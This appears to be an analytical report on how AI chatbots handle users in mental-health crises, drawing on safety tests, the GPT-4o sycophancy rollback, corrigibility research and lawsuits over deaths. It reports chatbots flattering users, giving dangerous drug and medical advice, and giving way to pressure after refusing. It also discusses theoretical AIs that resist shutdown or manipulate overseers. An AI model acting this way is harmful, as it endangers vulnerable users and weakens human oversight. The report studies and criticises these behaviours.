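None of these results show what users did next, and a reply can follow every guideline without leading the person to call anyone.

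### Do the newest models keep improving?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, reports further gains in conversations about self-harm where no single message reveals the danger. GPT-6 Astra also did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all six of OpenAI's tests for users under 18, one of which covers self-harm, and it refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI ran its main safety tests without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so the product may do better than the model alone.

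Anthropic's progress has been less steady. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that some replies about suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before every conversation on Anthropic's own site. In the card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported mixed results on safety in general and said the system prompt had again helped.

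A system prompt is quick to change, but it protects only the people whose conversations include it. Someone who uses the same model through another company's app depends on that company's own instructions. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises Anthropic for reporting the decline quietly beneath a reassuring headline. It adds that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show comparable regressions.

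### What do independent tests find?

In August 2026, the independent research group Transluce published a test that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models released since May 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots, which helped make the simulated users more realistic. Newer models responded significantly better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. This weakness is serious, since ChatGPT helped Austin Gordon turn a childhood book into a farewell, and Sewell Setzer's last messages were part of a roleplay.

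The most detailed recent results come from *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and a language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. The researchers could copy a conversation at a key moment and, for instance, have the teenager accept help in one copy and decline it in the other. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the chatbots' replies on 22 criteria.

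They ran the scenarios once with no added instructions and once with a prompt saying that the user was a teenager and telling the chatbot to put safety first. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it. Individual chatbots' failure rates without the prompt ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Those totals include matters such as diagnosing an illness or encouraging emotional dependence. The table gives failure rates for six of the models on the criteria for acute danger, which cover suicide, self-harm, abuse, violence, psychosis, eating disorders and drugs.

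| Model | No added prompt | With the teenager prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high reasoning (Meta) | 25.6% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 26.5% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 44.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 51.8% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 52.6% | 30.2% |

These rates are higher than the chance of failure in any one conversation, because each scenario averaged about nine versions and a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any of them. In individual branches without the prompt, the failure rate across all criteria was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when they declined it.

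The prompt did little to improve responses in some of the most dangerous situations. Chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases, with or without the prompt. When a teenager disclosed recent self-harm, they failed to check for injury and suicidal intent about three quarters of the time. A year earlier, Common Sense Media (2025) had found a similar weakness in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, which had improved on explicit suicide content but still failed to recognise common mental health conditions.

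Some replies also got worse when the simulated teenager kept pressing after a refusal. Failures rose by 11.9 percentage points on helping with substance misuse, 11.8 on diagnosing mental illness and 9.7 on advice about medication. The prompt reduced these increases to 4.0, 9.9 and 7.7 points. In one conversation, a 16-year-old with nightmares about a violent aunt repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether they had post-traumatic stress disorder. The model declined to diagnose them at first, but said in its seventh reply that they probably did. A premature diagnosis is much less dangerous than help with a suicide plan, and the researchers do not report a similar rise on the suicide criteria. But Sam Nelson got drug advice from ChatGPT in much the same way, by asking again after it refused.

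Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they produce before a reply, which gives some idea of why they fail. When the reasoning mentioned a risk but did not include a plan for every necessary step, 58% of the replies failed, hardly better than the 66% when it missed the risk. When the plan covered every step, only 14% failed. Some chatbots deliberately skipped a step, almost always because the teenager had refused help. Training a model to detect danger is therefore probably not enough unless it also learns how to respond, including when the user refuses help.

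The grading is the weakest part of the study. Claude Sonnet 5.5's grades matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of the ratings they checked, but most of those ratings only marked a criterion as not applicable. On the 58 ratings that judged an actual reply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves, including about how far a chatbot should probe for risk without raising new worries. The researchers tested the models directly rather than through the companies' apps, which may have extra filters and crisis messages. The large differences between models are more convincing than any exact rate.

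### Did ChatGPT's teenage mode make replies safer?

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested the app itself before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers on 18 August, using the same 390 mental health prompts both times on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
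|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, though 88% offered some kind of resource both times. For prompts about depression, the share that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or help teenagers hide it, so its main fault was failing to connect them with help.

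These results are more mixed than the institute's verdict of "unacceptable risk" suggests. ChatGPT recommended a trusted adult more often after the launch, and a 13-year-old with a parent in the next room may get help faster by telling the parent than by ringing a hotline. The drop in questions is more worrying. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often one that checked on immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% of replies contained a question. Without asking, a chatbot can't find out whether someone has already hurt themselves. The replies also became about half as long but harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level.

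The institute can't tell how much of this came from the new mode, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. It also did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed.

OpenAI says the tests do not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company replied that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period. The test results and the company's data could both be right, since the total might rise because more teenagers used ChatGPT or because it showed hotlines to people who didn't need them. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in answer to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for one. The share of teenagers in danger who received a referral would be a more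 useful figure.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media, which runs the institute, receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses. Any influence from this funding probably made the verdict milder.

### When a refusal leaves someone alone

A chatbot could avoid almost every dangerous reply by refusing to discuss suicide, drugs or abuse, but practitioners interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) thought a bare refusal could itself do harm. The 19 social workers, therapists and others, who all work with vulnerable young people, judged chatbots' replies to invented messages. One said that a child who already believes nobody will help, and who finally asks and gets nothing, may conclude there is no point in asking again.

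The practitioners were equally alarmed by some of the helpful replies. In one scenario, a young person mentioned failing a test and then asked where to find dangerous places, and a practitioner feared that a chatbot might supply the locations. Besides answering or refusing outright, a chatbot can withhold the dangerous part and ask what has happened and who could help. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to do something similar, refusing only the unsafe part of a request.

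The wording of a referral matters too. In one scenario, a 14-year-old had a 33-year-old partner. A practitioner doubted that the child would call a sexual assault line, because the name implies violence and the child might not see the relationship as violent. Other practitioners warned that children stop reading long replies after the first paragraph, and that advice to tell a parent can backfire when the parent is the danger.

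This is expert opinion, not a measurement of what refusals do to children. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the replies came from older models. Each conversation also had only one message from the child. Still, the concern fits Nelson's case, since ChatGPT's first refusal did not change his plan. Referrals can fail too. Alice Carrier had already rejected the crisis number, so repeating it would probably not have helped her, but ChatGPT could have suggested that she contact a friend.

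### Do chatbots help some people in crisis?

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't show how often a chatbot saves someone. The survey covered only students who had chosen to keep using Replika, and it couldn't include anyone who had died after a bad reply. It also had no comparison group, and some of the thirty might have survived that night anyway.

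A randomised trial gives stronger evidence of a more modest benefit. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) studied 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Those who used Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, improved more over four weeks than those on a waiting list. But the trial measured symptoms and was far too small to detect an effect on suicide. Staff monitored the messages and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

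Ordinary chatbots reach many more people than Therabot. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) describe them as de facto mental health support for millions, and some of those people have no therapist or can't bring themselves to call a hotline. Several practitioners whom Cha and colleagues interviewed thought a chatbot could be useful to a young person with nowhere else to turn, provided it led them to a human. Nobody has yet measured how often chatbots do that. A company could start by asking consenting users whether they contacted anyone after seeing a crisis number, although the results would miss people who were too ill to answer or had died.

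## Why does patching the model afterwards not help those already harmed?

Newer chatbots answer people in obvious crisis better than older ones did, partly because companies have studied how the older ones failed. But a patch changes only a model's future replies, so it reduces the number of later victims and does nothing for people who have already acted on a bad reply. This limits the well-known argument that an AI that follows instructions is safer because people can correct it when it goes wrong.

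### The case for AI that people can correct

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They expected programmers to get a complex system's goals slightly wrong at first. A very capable system might then resist being shut down or changed, because either would stop it from achieving its existing goals. They saw no such problem with the AI of their day, because when somebody found a bug, people could "simply stop the system and modify it arbitrarily". More recently, Nayebi (2026) described corrigibility as a more neutral target than trying to specify all of human values.

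The alignment researcher Seth Herd built a practical proposal on the same advantage. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Herd argues that the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and think about anything, should aim to do what the people in charge tell them rather than act on values of their own. Those people could question the system, tell it to check with them before doing anything consequential, and "shut down and re-engineer" it if they disliked its answers. In a follow-up, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd writes that this reduces the need to get everything right on the first real try.

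Herd limits the argument to a slow transition from human-level to superhuman AI, and explained in the comments on the 2024 post that it was about AGI, not present-day AI. The chatbot cases therefore can't refute the argument, but they do test whether a mistake leaves enough time to correct it, which both the argument and OpenAI's promise to "course-correct" assume.

The mathematical model that Soares and colleagues used makes this assumption easy to see. An AI takes an action $a_1$. Its programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, which the AI observes as $o$, and the AI takes a second action $a_2$. The simplest way to define its goal is:

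$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}$$

Here $U_N$ is the programmers' first attempt at describing what they want, and $U_S$ rewards the AI for shutting down. If that reward is too small, the AI has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is too large, the AI has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues looked for a design that avoided both problems but did not find a fully satisfactory one.

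But the AI takes its first action before anyone can press the button. If $a_1$ is a reply telling someone that a dangerous drug is safe, even a perfect button does nothing for that person. Soares and colleagues set out to keep later corrections possible and never claimed that the first action would be harmless.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines a version of corrigibility in which an AI follows a human overseer's instructions without influencing that person inappropriately, and proves that this implies the AI will avoid harming the user. But somebody still has to recognise the danger and give the right instruction, and in a private conversation with a chatbot, usually only the user can do this in time. Sam Nelson told ChatGPT that he didn't want to hear about the dangers of a symptom, and it did roughly as he asked. A sycophantic chatbot also influences its overseer, because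 each approving reply makes the user less likely to object to the next one.

### How many people does a fault harm before the fix?

Suppose that a fault leads to serious harm in a share $p$ of a chatbot's $n$ daily conversations, and that the company takes $d$ days to fix it. If each of these conversations harms a different person, the number of people harmed before the fix is about:

$$H = p \times n \times d$$

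The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured $p$ for any real fault. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and the fault seriously harms one person per ten million conversations, the fault harms ten people a day. A fix after four days comes too late for 40 people, and a fix after 451 days comes too late for 4,510.

Fewer people are harmed if a company patches the model faster, releases new models to fewer people at first, or makes the fault rarer before release. Only the last lowers the risk to each person who uses the model on the first day.

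The formula best fits harms completed in one session. When the damage takes weeks, a patch might still arrive in time. Bowen Wan spent about 25 days reducing her epilepsy medicine, and on any of those days a better model might have persuaded her to call her doctor. Even then, a patch doesn't erase the old model's replies. A person can keep following a plan they have copied down. If they return to the same conversation, the new model gets the old replies as context and may continue in the same manner.

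The company also has to discover the fault. Suppose that people report a share $q$ of the harms, and that the company acts after $k$ reports. The average number of harms by the time the last of those reports arrives is:

$$\frac{k}{q}$$

If people report 1% of harms and the company waits for three reports, an average of about 300 harms will have occurred by the time the third report arrives. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(1-q)}/q$, where $k$ is the number of reports and $q$ is the share of harms reported. Here it is about 172, so it would not be surprising if the third report arrived after 150 harms or after 450. The table uses the same invented rate of ten harms a day.

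| Share of harms reported | Harms before the first report | Harms before the third report | Days until the third report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 1% | 100 | 300 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 |

Any time the company then spends on the repair adds more. At ten harms a day, a five-day repair adds another 50.

Deaths that follow a conversation are probably very rarely reported. If one in 64 reaches an incident database, as in the earlier illustration, a company relying on the database would see its third case after about 192 deaths. The company may want more than three cases, because a few reported deaths among so many users could be a coincidence.

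### How long did GPT-4o stay in ChatGPT?

GPT-4o is the best real-world test of these ideas because OpenAI corrected one of its faults within days but kept the model itself much longer. The dates come from OpenAI and Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Released GPT-4o |
| 24–25 April 2025 | Released an update that made it more sycophantic |
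| 27 April 2025 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the effect |
| 28–29 April 2025 | Restored the previous version |
| 7 August 2025 | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users |
| September 2025 | Announced that some sensitive conversations would switch to other models |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Removed it from ChatGPT |

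OpenAI corrected the April update about as fast as anyone could reasonably expect. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt late that night. The full rollback began on Monday and took around 24 hours. Even so, the update was fully in place for about four days, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful statements. Nobody knows whether anyone was seriously harmed in those four days.

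OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before release. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later said that doing so was "the wrong call".

The fault was also unusually easy to see. A chatbot that flatters everyone will soon attract complaints, so OpenAI didn't have to wait for reports of injuries. If a model gave bad answers only to people who had been awake for two nights, the fault could go unnoticed for much longer.

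The rollback did not fix the faults that GPT-4o already had. Adam Raine died on 11 April, about two weeks before the bad update came out, so reversing it sooner could not have saved him. Lawdragon (2026), in an article republished by the Raine family's lawyers, notes that the rollback came less than three weeks after his death. The rollback probably returned users to the version he had been using at the end of his life. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August, and Nelson, Alice Carrier and Zane Shamblin all died in those months.

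### Why did users fight to keep it?

Soares and colleagues worried about an AI that would resist correction, but the resistance to removing GPT-4o came from many of its users, not from the model. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 and reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

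Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, posted on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Some people missed the way the model talked or the relationship they had formed with it. Others thought its replacements were worse, or objected to how OpenAI had handled the change. One person can write hundreds of posts, so the total doesn't show how many users felt this way.

Some objections were practical. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some users had built their work around GPT-4o and lost access to the model without warning. Others objected to losing the choice of model, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

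Users' attachment to a model is a more worrying reason. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem. This can happen without the model planning it, because training that rewards pleasing replies produces a model that people want to keep. The people most attached to it may include those it is harming. Austin Gordon may be an example. According to the lawsuit over his death, he was glad to have GPT-4o back.

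OpenAI added a safeguard after restoring the model. According to Wu, the company confirmed in September that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Gordon opened his last thread less than two weeks later, and the replies were still bad, so the switching either didn't happen there or didn't help enough.

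On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 15 days. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that means 0.1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users at the time, about 900,000 people still used it, and they were probably more attached to it than most. Wan, one of its last users, died the day before the removal, though nobody can know whether removing it earlier would have saved her.

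A gradual withdrawal can be kinder to users, because losing a model suddenly may also hurt people who depend on it. Wu cites research finding that some users experienced the closure of Soulmate AI, a companion chatbot, as a death. But if the model is dangerous, a notice period exposes users to it for longer. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o for creative writing and office work while sending every conversation about health or distress to a newer model, though it would have had to recognise those conversations reliably.

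Even the final removal applied only to ChatGPT. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the retired models remained available through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build the models into their own products. OpenAI removed one version of GPT-4o from the API four days later, but Wu reports that an older version, from November 2024, was still there in August 2026.

### Don't medicine and aviation learn from their first victims too?

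Doctors discovered many side effects only after patients had suffered them, and engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes. Few people conclude that nobody should have flown or taken medicine. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that helps hundreds of millions of people might be worth having even if its developers learn about some faults too late to help the people harmed.

This is a good reply, because no test before release can find every rare harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs with probability $p$ per conversation, researchers need about $3/p$ conversations. For a harm that occurs once in ten million conversations, they would need about 30 million. Transluce's test, one of the largest, simulated just over 50,000.

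Medicine and aviation do a great deal before and after release that chatbot companies don't. Drug companies normally test a new medicine on volunteers under medical supervision, and its use then grows over months or years. OpenAI tried its April update on a small number of users and then gave it to everyone within about a day. Independent investigators usually publish what they found after an air crash, but when a death follows a chatbot conversation, the log often stays with the company and the family unless somebody sues.

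Aviation also learns from near misses, which are much more common than crashes, and chatbot companies could do the same. If one unsafe reply in a thousand leads to serious harm (again an invented figure), the 300 harms in the earlier example would mean 300,000 unsafe replies, and a company could find some of them in its logs long before the third report of an injury. Nelson had a near miss two weeks before he died, when ChatGPT reassured him about a symptom of an overdose that he survived. If a reviewer had seen that conversation, OpenAI could have changed how the model answered such questions or limited what it would discuss with him.

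Companies could also follow the example of product recalls. When a car maker finds faulty brakes, it repairs the new cars and writes to the owners of those already sold. A chatbot company that finds it has given dangerous advice about a medicine could search for the users who received it and send them a correction. This would not help someone who had died, but it could reach a person in the second week of a harmful plan. The search would involve private medical conversations, so the company should probably ask users' permission in advance.

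### Could standing instructions prevent the first harm?

People can give an AI instructions before it makes a mistake. Herd wants people to tell an AI in advance to check before doing anything consequential, and *Giving AIs safe motivations* is fairly optimistic that instructions can rule out the worst behaviour. The essay's examples include sabotage and directly harming people, which would plainly violate almost any reasonable set of instructions.

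Standing instructions can help chatbots too. In the SAFE-Teen study, the added prompt about teenagers' safety cut the overall failure rate by about two fifths, but it did not help chatbots detect indirect signs of suicide risk. In real use, such a prompt would apply from the first conversation.

Many dangerous replies don't plainly break any instruction. A quick answer about payday loans is helpful unless the user has already mentioned a gambling problem. An instruction to take special care with people in danger works only if the model can recognize that they are in danger.

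"Check first" is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to an AI that acts for itself. If a chatbot only writes messages, the user is the one who takes any consequential action, so the chatbot has to check before sending a reply that might lead to such an action. Usually it can check only with the user. Asking "Are you sure you want to resign?" may help someone who is merely angry, but a person in a manic episode will probably say yes. A real check would need someone else, such as a trusted contact or a company reviewer, and could take too long.

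Herd's follow-up deals with a related problem. An AI whose top priority is its latest instruction has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that instruction. Herd tentatively proposes ranking the instructions, with shutting down on request first, staying open to new instructions second, and the current task third. A similar ranking for a chatbot could put the user's safety above the latest request. OpenAI and Anthropic already try to train their models in roughly this way, so the harder part is getting a model to apply the ranking after hundreds of friendly messages.

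When standing instructions do work, they make dangerous replies rarer from the start. This protection doesn't depend on anyone being able to correct the model later, although each correction can improve the instructions for the next release.

### Would an AI that acted on its own values do better?

One could conclude from these cases that obedience is the problem, because an AI that cared about people could have refused to help Nelson no matter what he asked for. A commenter on Herd's follow-up argues similarly that no list of forbidden requests can cover every way of causing harm, so a model has to weigh the consequences for itself, using an understanding of human values.

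But an AI with values of its own can make a fatal mistake just as quickly. It might believe that respecting someone's choices means helping with a farewell letter, or have excellent values but misread a symptom. If it also resists correction, it will keep making the mistake.

A rough comparison shows how much better such an AI would need to be. Suppose an instruction-following AI harms a share $p_c$ of its conversations until people fix it after $d$ days. An AI that nobody can correct harms a smaller share, $p_v$, for the whole period of $T$ days. If people use both equally, the second harms fewer people only when:

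$$\frac{p_v}{p_c} < \frac{d}{T}$$

If a fix takes 30 days, an AI that nobody can correct must be less than about one twelfth as harmful per day as a correctable one to do less total harm over a year. This calculation favors correction because it assumes that one fix removes the fault completely and that nobody introduces a new one. It also puts value-driven AI at a disadvantage by treating it as uncorrectable, when a system with good values might accept correction willingly.

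*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives another reason to prefer instruction-following. It argues that an AI pursuing long-term goals of its own could do great damage if those goals were even slightly wrong, whereas one that follows instructions safely leaves more room for error. This argument is about the AI's goals, so it is less reassuring for an individual user. One careless reply about a medicine can kill someone even if the model's only goal is to answer the question.

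In practice, developers combine the two designs by training chatbots to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones, and Herd expects this mixture to continue. The single-conversation cases are a reason to strengthen the training to refuse, so that a user's latest request counts for less when it could seriously hurt them, but not a reason to give up the ability to correct the model.

### What can the courts do for people already harmed?

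People harmed, and the families of those who died, can sue for compensation. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death or injury, and KQED described the question as open on 1 December.

Most of these cases rely on ordinary law about dangerous products and careless conduct. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under strict product liability, they wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they would still have to prove that the defect caused the harm. In most of these cases, the evidence is weakest on that point.

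Their suit, filed in August 2025, is ongoing, and coordinating it with other cases did not decide who is right. The San Francisco court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists it alongside the suits over Shamblin, Joshua Enneking, Hannah Madden and others, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve coordinated cases. Tech Justice Law expects the three suits it announced in October, including the one over Mathias Habib's death, to join them.

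In April 2026, a federal judge refused OpenAI's request to dismiss a suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself, or to pause it while related cases went ahead in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The family can continue the suit, but nobody has yet had to prove what ChatGPT did.

Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, told Lawdragon that it is hard to value such cases or to know what courts will do. This uncertainty gives both sides a reason to settle. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the suit brought by Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, along with related cases. They did not disclose the amounts. A settlement can spare a family years of litigation, but this one also meant that no jury decided whether Character.AI's chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

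Winning a case also doesn't guarantee payment. Character.AI, once valued at about $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing potential liabilities from lawsuits as one reason. Under American law, bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, and people with injury claims are normally paid after lenders whose loans are secured by its assets. When it filed, the company agreed to sell some of its assets to The Walt Disney Company for $20 million. Families who had already settled may be in a better position, particularly if Google is paying part of the money, but the terms are secret. Anyone harmed by a small chatbot company could face the same problem.

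On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The examples include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, so courts in nine states may now consider many of the same claims and could reach different conclusions.

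The states' suits against OpenAI would mainly help future users. If the states win, courts could order OpenAI to change its products or advertising and to pay penalties, which usually go to the state. Some consumer laws also allow refunds, but returning a subscription fee would mean little to a bereaved family.

A court can sometimes act quickly enough to protect the person who is suing. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco court that she was in immediate danger from a former boyfriend who would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that within days a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account when it first learned of the situation. The order could help because the worst harm she feared had not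 yet happened.

How much money can repair past harm depends on the kind of loss. The Raines are claiming funeral costs and the financial support Adam would have given his family as an adult, but neither comes close to what they lost. A survivor with a lasting injury could use an award to pay for treatment and replace lost earnings. Damages come nearest to undoing the harm when the loss was purely financial. If Madden wins, an award could cover her debts and the salary she gave up, but it would arrive years after she needed the money to keep her home.
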